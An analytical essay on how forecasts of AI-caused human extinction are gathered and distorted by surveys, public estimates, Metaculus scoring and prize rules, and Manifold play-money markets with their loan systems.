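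The respondents were certainly self-selected to some extent. Dietterich read the questions and declined because he thought many of them took the danger for granted. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored the invitation and suspects that such surveys attract people who are junior or keen to be heard. Grace and colleagues, however, found that seniority made little difference to estimates of extremely bad outcomes. Some of the selection bias lowered the survey's overall estimates, because researchers who took their first degree in Asia were less likely to respond, and those who did gave higher probabilities of extinction or disempowerment.

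Selection effects can be large when the respondents are people who chose to attend an event. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed people at a Harvard event on the subject before it began, using a version of the basic question. Their mean answer was 50.5%, and their median fell in the 40% to 60% band, roughly ten times the researchers' median. The wording differed slightly and more than two years passed between the surveys, but much of the gap probably comes from who chose to attend.

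### Numbers with names attached

People who state a personal probability in public choose whether to speak, and often choose the event and deadline their estimate covers. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that AI could kill all humans and put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) cites this estimate alongside two higher ones from other researchers. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes two well-known estimates from earlier years.

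| Speaker | Probability | Event | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | Above 10% | AI kills all humans | Ten years |
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind | About 50% | Human extinction | None given |
| Marcus Williams, OpenAI (as reported) | 70% | Human extinction, if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown | Three years |
| Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic | 10–25% | Something goes "catastrophically wrong" for civilisation | None given |
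| Yoshua Bengio, computer scientist | 20% | AI "turns out catastrophic" | None given |

These figures cannot be ranked by size. Amodei's 25% covers disasters that most people might survive, so his probability of extinction may be much lower. Hubinger gave only a minimum, which comes to about 1% a year if the danger is constant. Williams's 70% comes to about 33% a year, but it applies only if there is no regulation or slowdown. Someone who expected governments to step in could agree with Williams and still think extinction unlikely.

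Because these statements aren't scored, nobody has to settle exactly what they mean, and they change as people repeat them. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quotes Hubinger's ten-year estimate correctly but then describes it as the chance of destruction by 2030. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists public estimates from below 0.01%, by the AI researcher Yann LeCun, to 99.9%, by the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy. Scribner gives Yampolskiy's figure as 99.99%, which implies a 0.01% chance of survival instead of 0.1%.

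### Motives on both sides

Critics often suspect that people publish high numbers because they benefit from them. Shendruk argues that talk of extinction benefits somebody in the industry and distracts the public from the harm AI already does. An AI company might hope to impress investors and recruits with its product's power, or to bring about rules that smaller rivals could not afford to follow. When several AI chief executives called for a slowdown in September 2026, TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* reported that China regarded the call as a "Cold War tactic". Campaigners for AI safety also compete for attention and donations.

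Other motives encourage people to give low estimates or none. An executive may worry that a frank estimate would frighten customers, lower the share price or invite regulation. A researcher may fear looking foolish to colleagues. Shendruk's list of estimates gives the figure for Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, as ">0%", which rules out only zero.

There is little evidence for any of these motives. A 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues gives slight support to the fear of ridicule, since 55% of the researchers asked thought that people's concerns about future AI risks were due largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research. A researcher who voices such concerns can therefore expect some colleagues to think she has misunderstood the field, but this doesn't show that anyone has lowered an estimate to avoid embarrassment.

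Ordinary researchers' median estimate for extremely bad outcomes was the same in 2023 as in 2016, and the mean fell in the year after ChatGPT appeared. If commercial hype were inflating these estimates, they should have risen as the industry grew. AI Impacts also found median extinction estimates of at least 5% both in industry and in universities, although this comparison is too coarse to rule out a modest difference. The comparison also does not test the motives of executives, who have more at stake and a larger audience.

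Motives can also affect the people who ask the questions. AI Impacts has received money from organisations that support effective altruism, a movement in which many people worry that AI could cause human extinction. Some researchers told Scientific American that this funding may have influenced the survey's framing. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, replies that money for such work is easy to find and that much of it goes to paying respondents to reduce bias.

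Readers can rarely infer a speaker's motive from the probability the speaker gives. Hubinger's statement might attract people to Anthropic by making its technology sound formidable, or it might persuade lawmakers to restrict that technology. Actions that require a personal sacrifice are better evidence of motive. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a warning about extinction, which suggests that the warning was sincere, but his resignation does not make extinction any more or less likely.

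### Harford's objection, and the trouble with words

In *The problem with P(doom)*, the economist Tim Harford (2026) doubts that estimates of "P(doom)", the usual shorthand for somebody's probability of an AI disaster, are useful, and asks what a sensible one would look like. The psychologist Philip Tetlock made forecasters accountable by having them predict something measurable by a set date, then waiting to see whether they were right. That method is little help with a prediction that everyone will die, because nobody would be left to check it. Harford argues that without such accountability, a forecast may be small talk, or a bid for attention or reputation. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose own estimate is between 10% and 20%, told CNN that anyone who gives such a number is "really just making a wild guess".

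Harford adds that even a correct number can leave out what matters. He tells of a mainframe manufacturer whose planners carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power but did not think seriously about what kind of machine would supply it. They could have forecast demand perfectly and still have failed to anticipate laptops. Similarly, a government that learned that the risk from AI was exactly 7% would not know whether to worry about a runaway system or a terrorist using a chatbot.

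People who don't give a probability as a number usually use a phrase, which is vague in the way Tetlock set out to fix. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed by 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, warns of "a real risk" that AI development will outrun people's ability to understand or control it. A signatory who puts that risk at 2% and another who puts it at 60% could both accept the wording. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, reports that the researcher Paul Christiano now sees a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term. *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists Christiano's earlier estimate of doom as 46%, but readers can't tell from the new warning whether his estimate has risen or fallen.

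Numbers at least expose such disagreements, even when they are guesses. AI Impacts similarly argues that its surveys disproved the common assumption that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction, though it does not regard researchers' forecasts as reliable. It also points out that a government deciding whether to regulate AI is already relying on somebody's guess. Harford's objection is stronger against a bare number than against one given with a defined event, a deadline and reasons.

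### The case for simply asking

For questions about extinction, a more complicated method of eliciting estimates has to do better than simply asking people. Lehmann's review, *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, concludes that unrewarded reports mostly do well, and that a mechanism can make answers worse if people misunderstand it. Payment may also weaken the interest that made respondents careful. In one experiment that Lehmann describes, participants who were paid when their reports agreed with other people's soon learned to coordinate on false answers that paid better. Participants who received a flat fee were more truthful.

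Participants in that experiment could be honest without effort because they only had to report a signal they had already seen. Forecasting takes research, so asking without offering a reward may work less well there.

Unrewarded answers can also be biased when one answer looks better to others. Lehmann cites a study in which people said they would give 77% of their earnings to charity, while a separate group giving real money gave 44%. People who state a probability of doom in front of colleagues, customers or supporters are under similar pressure. An organiser can reduce it by collecting answers privately and publishing them without names, which costs no money and works even when there is no outcome to score the answers against.

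## Reputation scores and contest prizes

Unlike survey respondents, Metaculus users compete for rank, medals and sometimes cash. The site applies the same scoring system to questions about AI catastrophe that stay open until 2100.

### How Metaculus scores a forecast

According to Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, all the site's scores are based on the logarithmic rule. The baseline score rescales that rule so that a forecast of 50% earns 0 and a perfect forecast earns 100. A user who forecasts 80% gains 68 points if the event happens and loses 132 if it doesn't. Metaculus accepts only forecasts between 0.1% and 99.9%, so the worst possible baseline score is −897 instead of minus infinity.

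The peer score compares a user with everyone else who answered the same question. It is 100 times the average gap between her logarithmic score and each of theirs. Suppose she says 5% and two other people each say 20%. If the event doesn't happen, she gets 17.2 points and the others get −8.6 each. If it does happen, she gets −138.6 and they get 69.3 each. The peer scores on a question always add up to zero.

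Both scores are averages over the life of the question. A forecast stands until the user changes it, and she scores zero for the time before her first forecast. Coverage is Metaculus's term for the share of the question's life during which she had a forecast standing.

Averaging scores over time could distort forecasts of events that may happen early. Suppose an event has a 5% chance of happening at the end of the first year of a ten-year question and can't happen later. If the average ran only until the question resolved, a first-year forecast would determine the whole score after a "yes" but only a tenth of it after a "no". By the λ formula with λ = 10, the forecaster's best report would be about 34%. Metaculus prevents this by counting the nine years after an early "yes" as zeros, so the first year has the same weight either way. But users still get their points sooner after a "yes", so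 the impatience that Hoga and Lehmann studied on the site could matter.

Forecasters with good records on Metaculus earn medals, which appear on their profiles. The top 1% of users in a category get gold, the next 1% silver and the next 3% bronze, according to Metaculus' *Medals FAQ*. Some tournaments also pay cash. The Metaculus Cup that runs from August 2026 to January 2027 has a prize pool of $5,000 (Metaculus, 2026). The organisers of the Good Judgment Project, the research tournament from which the website Good Judgment Open grew, rewarded the top 2% of forecasters by naming them superforecasters and paying for their travel to a conference.

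### The questions about 2100

Most of the site's catastrophe forecasts come from a set of questions that opened in 2018 and 2019. Tamay (2018) asked whether, by 2100, the human population will fall by at least 10% within any period of five years or less. Other questions in Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series* ask what would cause such a catastrophe and how many people it would kill. The series defines near-extinction as a catastrophe of this kind that also reduces the population by at least 95% within 25 years, leaving at most about 400 million people alive.

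Two questions outside the series are about more complete disasters. *Will humans go extinct before 2100?* (jzima, 2017) covers extinction from any cause. *Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000* (lbiii, 2024) has the same threshold as the XPT. The table gives each question's community prediction, a median that gives recent forecasts more weight.

| Event | Probability | Forecasters | Date of figure |
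|---|---|---|---|
| Population falls by at least 10% within five years, by 2100 | 35% | 413 | Between October 2025 and June 2026 |
| AI is the cause, if a catastrophe of that size happens | 25% | 468 | Between October 2025 and June 2026 |
| An AI catastrophe reduces the population by at least 95%, if one happens | 30% | 304 | Between October 2025 and June 2026 |
| AI reduces the population below 5,000 before 2100 | 2% | 76 | October 2025 |
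| Humans go extinct before 2100, from any cause | 1% | About 1,800 | October 2025 |

Multiplying the first two figures gives about a 9% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100, and including the third gives a 2.6% chance of near-extinction from AI. These results may not match any Metaculus forecaster's own estimate, because different people answered each question. *Probability of AI-caused disaster* used the same method with earlier figures and reported a 13.2% chance of an AI catastrophe.

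The figures have been inconsistent for years. At one time, Metaculus put the chance of near-extinction by 2100 at 1% and full extinction at 2%, which is impossible because extinction would also count as near-extinction. Later, *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk* found a 0.3% chance of extinction, while the Ragnarök questions implied a 12.16% chance that the population would fall by at least 95%. Both could be right only if nearly all such disasters leave survivors.

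The October 2025 figures are also odd, because the estimated chance that AI alone leaves fewer than 5,000 people is 2%, while the estimated chance of extinction from all causes is 1%. The gap might be explained by scenarios in which a few thousand people survive, and rounding may exaggerate it. However, *Probability of AI-caused disaster* cites an analysis in which the median estimate of the smallest population that can sustain a species is 4,169, so a group that small would already be close to extinction.

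Some community predictions also change a lot. In *Ragnarök Question Series*, Tamay asked whether an AI catastrophe would reduce the population by at least 95%. The community prediction on Metaculus was 68% in about October 2024, when 226 people had answered. It was 45% by the time 241 people had answered, and the latest figure is 30%. When the median was 50%, a quarter of the forecasts were below 15% and another quarter were above 87.5%. With forecasts spread this widely, the median can move a long way when a few people join or change their minds.

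Metaculus has also calculated forecasts that give more weight to users with better records. In September 2023, *Some global catastrophic risk estimates* used this method to estimate a 6.16% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 and a 3.39% chance of near-extinction from AI, about twice the June 2022 figures. Weighting lowered the estimated chance that the human population will fall by at least 95% from any cause from the 12.16% implied by the community predictions to 3.66%. The users with the best records may understand the risk better, or they may be used to questions on which dramatic events rarely happen.

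### What a score due in 2100 can motivate

In a discussion on the page of *Some global catastrophic risk estimates*, one user, half joking, advised others to give extinction the lowest probability Metaculus allows, because only survivors would see the scores. Another replied that the advice hardly matters, because the points will almost certainly never be worth anything to a user. Somebody estimated a 6% chance that the site still exists, a 1% chance that the user is alive and a 15% chance that the user then cares, which gives a combined chance of about one in 10,000 that the points will matter to the user.

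On those figures, users have almost no incentive to lie, and just as little to do careful research. A user who believes 3% but enters 0.1% would gain about four baseline points if humanity survived. Multiplied by one in 10,000, that gain is worth about 0.0004 points today.

Metaculus also awards medals. It groups questions by how long they are due to stay open, and a question that closes in 2100 can't count towards an accuracy medal before then. Users can already earn credit towards other medals on the same question, as its author gets credit every year for the number of people who forecast on it and commenters get credit for upvotes. So on a question about extinction, all the medals available today reward users for holding other users' attention or winning their approval.

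### When only the winner gets a prize

A contest can distort forecasts even if its questions resolve within weeks. Suppose an event has a 5% chance of happening, the contestant with the best score wins a single prize, and ties are broken at random. If ten rivals report 5%, a contestant who also reports 5% has a one in 11 chance of winning. If she reports zero instead, she has the best score whenever the event doesn't happen, so she wins 95% of the time.

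Reporting zero for an unlikely event can stop being the best way to win a contest once many others do it. Suppose a forecaster thinks an event has a 5% chance of happening, and all thirty of her rivals report zero. If she also reports zero, she has about a 3% chance of winning. If she reports anything higher, she wins whenever the event happens, so her chance is 5%. But if the event would destroy the prize, a higher report can't win her anything.

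| Rivals' reports | Her report | Chance of a prize if it survives the event | Chance if the event destroys it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten at 5% | 5% | 9.1% | 8.6% |
| Ten at 5% | 0% | 95% | 95% |
| Thirty at 0% | 0% | 3.2% | 3.1% |
| Thirty at 0% | Anything above 0% | 5% | 0% |

This can happen even if the prize keeps more than half its value after the event. If thirty rivals all forecast zero, the contestant does better to forecast zero too whenever λ, the relative value of a reward after the event, is below about 0.63.

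*Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, by Jens Witkowski and colleagues, summarises a 2007 proof by Kenneth Lichtendahl and Robert Winkler about two forecasters competing on one event. In the model, each forecaster cares partly about a proper score and partly about a bonus for beating the other. The more they care about the bonus, the less the proper score influences their reports, and they typically report more extreme probabilities than they believe.

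Some contestants do plan this way. The machine-learning website Kaggle runs an annual contest to predict college basketball games. Andrew Landgraf, who won in 2017, later explained that he had modelled each team's chances and other contestants' likely entries, then searched for the entry most likely to finish in the top five.

Exaggerated forecasts can still contain information. Suppose 100 people compete to forecast an event that has a 5% chance of happening, and 95 of them report zero while five report 100%. Each has a 1% chance of winning, and nobody can do better by switching. Anyone who honestly reported 5% would never win. The average report is 5%, which is correct, but the median is zero. Witkowski and colleagues cite a 2013 model by Lichtendahl and others in which a simple average of strategic forecasts is more accurate than one of honest forecasts. They add that more sophisticated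 ways of combining forecasts beat simple averaging in practice and can make good use of honest reports. If the event would destroy the prize, nobody has a reason to report 100%, so the average falls to zero too.

Metaculus no longer uses the prize formula that made this problem worst. For tournaments that ended before March 2024, it divided the prize money largely according to the exponential of each user's total logarithmic score relative to the crowd's median. Because an exponential undoes a logarithm, the payments resembled a rule that pays forecasters in proportion to the probability they gave to the outcome that occurred, which rewards exaggeration.

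The current formula divides the money in proportion to the square of each user's total peer score, and users with a negative total get nothing. With a single question, this is no better than one big prize. If ten people said 5%, one said 0.1%, and the event didn't happen, the person who said 0.1% would have the only positive score and take the whole pool.

More questions reduce the distortion. Squaring rewards luck as well as skill, but luck's share of the reward shrinks as questions accumulate. Suppose a good forecaster expects 10 peer points per question, with a standard deviation of 40. Luck accounts for 80% of the expected square of her total over four independent questions, but about 4% over 400. Metaculus calls the method "essentially proper" if a tournament has enough independent questions, and can give closely related questions less weight. Independence would be hard to achieve in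 a tournament about AI risk, because one technical advance could affect the answers to most of the questions.

### A lottery that restores honest reporting

Witkowski and colleagues prove that no single-prize contest can always make honesty the best strategy if the reports and outcomes fully determine the winner. They therefore propose a lottery called ELF (Event Lotteries Forecasting). Each of the *n* contestants starts with a 1/*n* chance of winning. The organiser raises that chance if the contestant's score is above the average score of the others and lowers it if the score is below, in both cases by 1/*n* times the difference. Scores must lie between 0 and 1, as they do if the organiser uses 1 minus the Brier score.

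A contestant's chance of winning is now a proper score, since her report doesn't affect the other contestants' scores. In the example with ten rivals at 5%, she wins 9.09% of the time by reporting 5% and 9.07% of the time by reporting zero. She no longer gains by reporting zero, but she also has almost no incentive to be accurate, because reporting 5% instead of zero adds only $1.14 to her expected winnings from a $5,000 prize.

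The lottery also often gives the prize to someone other than the best forecaster. With *n* forecasters, nobody's chance of winning can exceed 2/*n*, so the best of 100 wins at most 2% of the time. For one event and two forecasters, Witkowski and colleagues prove under mild conditions that any contest that rewards honest forecasts and picks the better forecaster more often than the lottery does must sometimes favour the worse one. An organiser also can't use the logarithmic score, which researchers recommend for very small probabilities, because it has no lower limit.

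A variant of ELF holds a separate lottery for each event and gives the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. As the number of events grows, the best forecaster becomes almost certain to win. But honesty is the best strategy under this variant only if contestants believe the events are independent, so the variant would also be difficult to use in a tournament on AI risk.

Neither version helps with extinction, because the best report is still zero if the event destroys the prize.

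### Withheld information, copying and easy questions

In 2021, Nuño Sempere and Alex Lawsen described other ways that forecasting platforms reward the wrong behaviour. They found that Good Judgment Open's scoring rule was not proper and that Metaculus tournaments discouraged people from sharing what they knew.

Peer scores have not solved the second problem. Suppose everyone says 5% and one user discovers that the right figure is 10%. If she changes her forecast without explaining why, she can expect about two peer points. If she explains her reasons and everyone follows her, she can expect none. Sharing doesn't lower her baseline score, which depends only on her own forecasts, but it may lower her rank. The medals for comments give her some reason to share.

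Users can score well by copying the community prediction, because it is better than most individual forecasts. If many people copy, the median reflects fewer independent judgments than there are forecasters. Metaculus responded by hiding the community prediction when a question opens, and in some tournaments it gives extra weight to forecasts from that period. According to Metaculus, the hidden period usually lasts two or three days. That may be enough for a question that closes next month, but three days is about 0.01% of the life of a question that runs from 2018 to 2100.

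Users can also raise their scores by choosing what to forecast. A user who correctly puts an event at 99% can expect 92 baseline points, while one who correctly puts an event at 50% gets none. The way to get a high total is therefore to answer as many easy questions as possible. Peer scores largely correct for difficulty, because other users also do well on easy questions.

When Metaculus first ranked people by their average peer score, the leaders were people who had answered fewer than five questions and been lucky. The site then treated anyone with fewer than 40 questions as having scored zero on the missing ones. Under that system, a user who averaged 20 points over 40 questions would lower her average by joining another question halfway through, even if she forecast just as well from then on. Since 2024, Metaculus has weighted the average by coverage, which removes that penalty, and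 has replaced the minimum of 40 questions with a minimum coverage of 30. A user with an average of 20 still has a reason to avoid a question on which she expects to score only 5. *Challenges in evaluating forecaster performance* argues that natural measures for comparing forecasters all create distortions of this kind.

### Do forecasters care about being right?

Defenders of reputation-based platforms can reply that most users forecast because they enjoy being right. For questions about 2100, even a slight preference for accuracy should outweigh a gain of 0.0004 points. The published figures support this to some extent. If most users were trying to maximise their scores in 2100, the medians for extinction and for a population below 5,000 would be at the 0.1% minimum, but in October 2025 they were 1% and 2%.

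Some users may still have entered the minimum to look clever. A median limits their influence without removing it. If a fifth of forecasters entered 0.1% whatever they believed, the published median would be the 37.5th percentile of the sincere forecasts instead of the 50th.

But wanting to be right isn't enough to make a forecaster accurate. A user who is overconfident on short questions finds out within weeks and can adjust, but she gets no such correction on questions about 2100. The contradictions between the community predictions suggest that users have done little to reconcile their answers. *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk* repeats an experienced forecaster's complaint that these questions offer terrible feedback and no incentive to do well. The same forecaster thought that one of their own comments had shifted a community estimate by about 10%. Reputation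 on Metaculus may therefore make these forecasts sincere without making them well informed.

It is also becoming less clear whose reputation is at stake. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that AI agents held five of the top ten places in the Metaculus Cup by late August 2026. An agent's developers may want it to be right, and they can use its scores on questions that resolve soon to improve it, but they have no such scores for extinction by 2100.

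## Play-money markets

Traders in a prediction market buy or sell shares at the current price, and the price after each trade becomes the market's forecast. They don't have to enter a probability, as Metaculus users do. Manifold uses play money called mana. A "yes" share pays 1 mana if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't, and a "no" share does the reverse, so a "yes" price of 0.14 mana implies a probability of 14%. A trader who thinks the probability is 20% expects to gain 0.06 mana per "yes" share at that price, and buying shares pushes the price up towards 0.20 mana.

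### How a trade moves the price

In a small market, two people rarely want to trade at the same moment, so Manifold uses an automated market maker, a program that will always trade from its own pool of shares. According to Manifold's *Guide to Market Types*, the program keeps a weighted geometric mean of its "yes" and "no" shares constant, with weights that depend on the creator's starting probability. If that probability is 50%, the product of the two share counts stays constant. *Automated Exchange Economies* (2025) explains that under a constant-product rule, the relative price of two assets is the ratio of their balances in the pool. The probability of "yes" is then the number of "no" shares divided by the total number of shares.

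Suppose the pool holds 100 "yes" and 100 "no" shares, so their product is 10,000 and the price of "yes" is 50%. A trader spends 50 mana on "yes". Because a pair of one "yes" and one "no" share is always worth 1 mana, the program turns her mana into 50 of each and adds them to the pool, which now holds 150 of each. It then gives her "yes" shares from the pool until the product is back to 10,000, which leaves 66.7 in the pool and 83.3 in her account. The new price is 150 / 216.7, or 69%. She paid an average of 0.60 mana per share because the price rose as she bought.

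Moving a low price down takes much more mana than moving it up. If the pool holds 860 "yes" and 140 "no" shares, the price is 14%. A trader who thinks the probability is 3% would have to spend 1,113 mana on "no" to move the price there, and would gain 79 mana if the market resolved "no". Another trader could then return the price to 14% by spending 79 mana on "yes".

### What mana can buy

Mana has never been directly exchangeable for cash, but for a time users could donate it to a charity of their choice, initially at 100 mana to the dollar. Manifold introduced donations to answer a common complaint that nobody should care about trading fake currency. In 2024 it cut mana's value to a tenth. Manifold's *Why pivot* explains that users had bought about $130,000 of mana but were on track to donate more than $500,000, mostly from a grant, and that the company wanted to offer cash prizes, which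 it could not afford at the old rate.

The prizes used a separate currency, sweepcash, which Manifold used from September 2024 to 28 March 2025, according to *Manifold (prediction market)*. Manifold offered it only on selected markets and gave priority to those that would resolve soon, so a question about 2100 was a poor candidate. Manifold then told its investors that people had used sweepcash less than expected and had found it confusing, and it went back to play money.

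CryptoSlate's *Manifold Predictions Review* found no cash payout in May 2026. That month, Manifold traders gave a 37% chance that the site's next big change would involve turning mana into donations and a 10% chance that it would involve cashing mana out, which suggests that neither was possible at the time. Users can still spend mana on bets, new markets and a monthly subscription that starts at 500 mana.

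Manifold also lends mana against open positions and has often changed the terms. An older Manifold FAQ describes a free daily loan of 2% of the mana a user has bet. Traders commenting on *Manifold should lean into the loans system and improve it* (2026) remembered 4%, then 1.5%, then 1%. In January 2026, Manifold's *New financial system* (2026) confirmed free loans of 1% a day and introduced larger loans at 0.03% daily interest, or 11.6% a year. The larger loans soon required a subscription. Manifold also began paying 5% annual interest on positions but dropped it, partly because users were creating fake markets to collect it.

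### The markets on AI catastrophe

James Dillard's market "Will AI wipe out humanity before the year 2100" has far more traders than the others in the table. Dillard's *Manifold Creator* page showed it at 14% in June 2026, after 4.2 million mana of trading. The smaller markets cover disasters that most people would survive. One on Manifold is about whether AI will kill more than 5% of humans before 2030. Two other Manifold markets, *Before what year will a Rogue Artificial Intelligence cause at least 1 million deaths?* and *Will a Rogue Artificial Intelligence cause at least 1 million deaths before 2040?*, have the same creator.

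| Event | Deadline | Price | Traders | Date of figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI wipes out humanity | 2100 | 14% | 814 | June 2026 |
| AI kills more than 5% of humans | 2030 | 5% | 7 | March 2025 |
| Rogue AI causes a million deaths (yes/no market) | 2040 | 10% | 3 | April 2025 |
| Rogue AI causes a million deaths (choice of years) | 2030 | 3% | 8 | February 2026 |
| Same market | 2040 | 15% | 8 | February 2026 |
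| Same market | 2100 | 78% | 8 | February 2026 |

A later deadline cannot have a lower probability, because anything that happens before 2040 also happens before 2100. The market with a choice of years meets this condition automatically, because each answer covers a separate span of years and the total can only rise as the deadline gets later. Separate markets stay consistent only if traders keep them so. The two prices for a million deaths by 2040 differ by half, though opinion may have changed in the ten months between them. Oddly, the chance of AI killing 5% of humanity by 2030, about 400 million people, was higher than the chance of a rogue AI killing one million. But the dates again differ, and the rogue AI markets exclude deaths in which people use AI as a tool.

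A Manifold market on human extinction from any cause before 2030 showed a clearer contradiction. Its creator said it was trading below a market on extinction from AI alone, and attributed this to the conjunction fallacy, the tendency to judge a specific story more likely than the broader event that includes it.

Manifold's *Conditional on the following events* allows a stricter check of whether prices are consistent. In May 2026 it had two traders, betting on whether AI will reduce the population below 5,000 by 2100 if various things happen first. The price was 13% if revenue from deep learning doubles every two years until 2030 and 5% if it doesn't, so the overall probability must lie between those figures. But the price was 45% if somebody shuts down an AI system for seeking power before 2050 and 13% if nobody does, so the overall probability must also lie between 13% and 45%. Only 13%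 fits both ranges, and it would require certainty that revenue will keep doubling until 2030 and that nobody will shut down such a system before 2050.

Normally, a trader can profit when prices for different deadlines contradict each other. Suppose one market prices an event at 10% by 2030 and another prices it at 7% by 2100. A "no" share in the earlier market and a "yes" share in the later one together cost 0.97 mana and always pay at least 1 mana. If the event is extinction, however, the "yes" share can never pay a living owner, so a trader who wants a profit at settlement buys only the "no" share. Her trade lowers the 2030 price, but she has no reason to raise the 2100 price, even if that price is the wrong one.

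### What a price of 14% measures

The price of "yes" on extinction is 14%, seven times the Metaculus figure for AI reducing the population below 5,000. If traders cared only about the final payment, nobody would buy "yes" at any price.

The price can stay that high partly because betting against it pays so little. A "no" share bought at 0.86 mana pays 1 mana in 2100, a return of about 0.2% a year. Even a trader who is certain that humanity will survive would not buy "no" until the "yes" price reached 95% if she could earn 4% a year elsewhere. Below that price, a trader who plans to hold her shares until 2100 has no financial reason to trade in either direction, so people with other motives can set the price.

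One such motive is to express an opinion. scrooge mcduck compares these markets to opinion polls for this reason, and a commenter on Kendiukhov's *AI Doom Markets* calls them "mana-weighted polls", since accounts with more mana count for more. The clearest example is Manifold's *If AI wipes out humanity, which organization(s) will be primarily responsible*. Nobody can collect, because the question has an answer only after human extinction. In May 2026, its nine traders put Anthropic at 55% and OpenAI at 48%.

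Traders can also profit from price changes before a market resolves. A trader who buys "yes" at 14% and sells at 18% after alarming news makes 29% within days, and the next buyer may hope to do the same. In the discussion of Manifold's new loans, one trader considered a three-year market and hoped its price would move enough to let them sell long before it resolved. Such traders are predicting what other traders will think. If opinions respond to evidence about AI, a rise from 14% to 18% may contain information even though nothing keeps the price close to the correct probability.

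Status works similarly. Manifold's FAQ describes its users as competing for prestige, and the site values open positions at the current price when it calculates a user's net worth. A "yes" trader therefore looks more successful, and can borrow more, as soon as the price rises, whether or not she is right about what happens by 2100.

A subsidy does little to correct the price. Anyone can subsidize a market by adding mana to its pool, which lets traders make larger bets before the price moves. If the pool in the earlier example were ten times as large, lowering the price from 14% to 3% would earn 790 mana instead of 79 but tie up 11,130 mana instead of 1,113, so the return by 2100 would still be 7%.

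### How a free loan changes the incentive

Loans directly reduce the amount of mana a trader has tied up while she waits for a market to resolve. Each day Manifold lends her 1% of the mana still tied up in a position, and she repays the loan when she sells or the market resolves. She has borrowed back 63% of her stake after 100 days and 97% after a year. *Margin loans are good, and complement interest payments* (2026) points out that with such a loan, a position in effect ties up capital for a fixed time, however long the market runs. At 1% a day, this is about equivalent to tying up the whole stake for 100 days.

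The trader who is certain of survival and can earn 4% a year elsewhere would narrowly decline to buy a "no" share for 0.86 mana. She would lose 0.0093 mana in earnings over those 100 days. In 2100 she would repay the loan from her winnings and keep a profit of 0.14 mana, which is worth only 0.0073 mana today. She would take the bet if the "yes" price were above 17%. The table gives this threshold for other returns.

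| Return she can earn elsewhere | "Yes" price above which she bets "no", without loans | With free loans of 1% a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1% a year | 52% | 0.6% |
| 4% a year | 95% | 17% |
| 10% a year | 99.9% | 98% |

Loans matter a lot to patient traders but very little to people who can earn 10% a year elsewhere, as successful traders often can. One trader, commenting on Manifold's new system, reported making about 4,000 mana a month on a net worth of 121,000, or roughly 40% a year. With or without loans, that trader would waste mana by betting to correct a market that resolves in 2100, unless the price was likely to move soon. But the same trader said they raised the smallest advantage they would bet on from 1.8% to 4% when free loans stopped for a while, so loans do affect which errors people correct.

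Manifold also limits borrowing to 5% of a user's net worth on each market and 100% across all markets. A loan on a market that resolves in 2100 uses up part of that allowance for decades, and another commenter argued that the overall limit pushes people towards markets that resolve sooner.

*Problems with Manifold's Loan System* shows that free daily loans cannot fully offset the loss from waiting for a bet to settle. In its example, a trader who discounts future mana by 1% a day bets 100 mana on a fair coin toss that settles in a week. The bet is worth −6.8 mana to her without loans and −6.6 with them. Only an immediate loan of the whole stake would remove the loss.

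For an extinction market, that solution would be worse than the problem. A trader who could borrow her whole stake at once would pay nothing up front, keep the profit if humanity survived and never have to repay if it didn't. She would bet "no" at any price, even if she thought extinction was 50% likely. Lowering the cost of tying up a stake therefore pushes the price towards zero, whatever the risk.

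The same loans also make it cheaper to express alarm. A "yes" buyer who pays 0.14 mana gets nearly all of it back in loans within a year and doesn't have to repay them until 2100. If the price holds and she stays within the loan limits, her purchase costs less than 0.01 mana, discounted at 4% a year.

### For and against play money

Anyone can ask a question on a play-money market. The user scrooge mcduck created markets on several death tolls short of extinction, which should distort traders' incentives less. A commenter on Manifold's *Does an AI disaster kill at least 10,000,000 people before 2040?* wanted such markets to replace the ones on extinction. But they would not remove the distortion entirely. Commenting on the market about AI killing more than 5% of humans, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent advocate of the view that advanced AI will kill everyone, argued that most disasters of that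 size would leave no survivors. If he is right, the price would reflect only the cases in which Manifold could still settle the market. If the true chance of such a disaster were 10% and nine in ten of those disasters killed everyone, the price that best served a trader's interests would be about 1.1%.

Avoiding legal barriers used to be a strong reason to use play money. *Play Money And Reputation Systems* (2022) described the legal obstacles to real-money markets in the United States as nearly insurmountable, and its author had become less sceptical of the alternatives after seeing Metaculus and Manifold. By 2025, Manifold was telling investors that the legal barriers had mostly gone and that real-money rivals such as Kalshi were better placed to benefit.

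Manifold attracts people who know about AI. The company says many of its active users come from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and large financial firms. *A Manifold market leaked the AI extinction statement* describes how people with inside knowledge traded on a user's market about a forthcoming public statement on extinction risk, and so revealed it early. They traded for play money, but unlike traders on extinction itself, they could expect to see the result and collect their winnings.

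Every market in the table except Dillard's has fewer than ten traders. Even *If humanity survives to 2100*, which is meant to fix the incentives by having experts settle it in 2100, had only 17 by September 2025.

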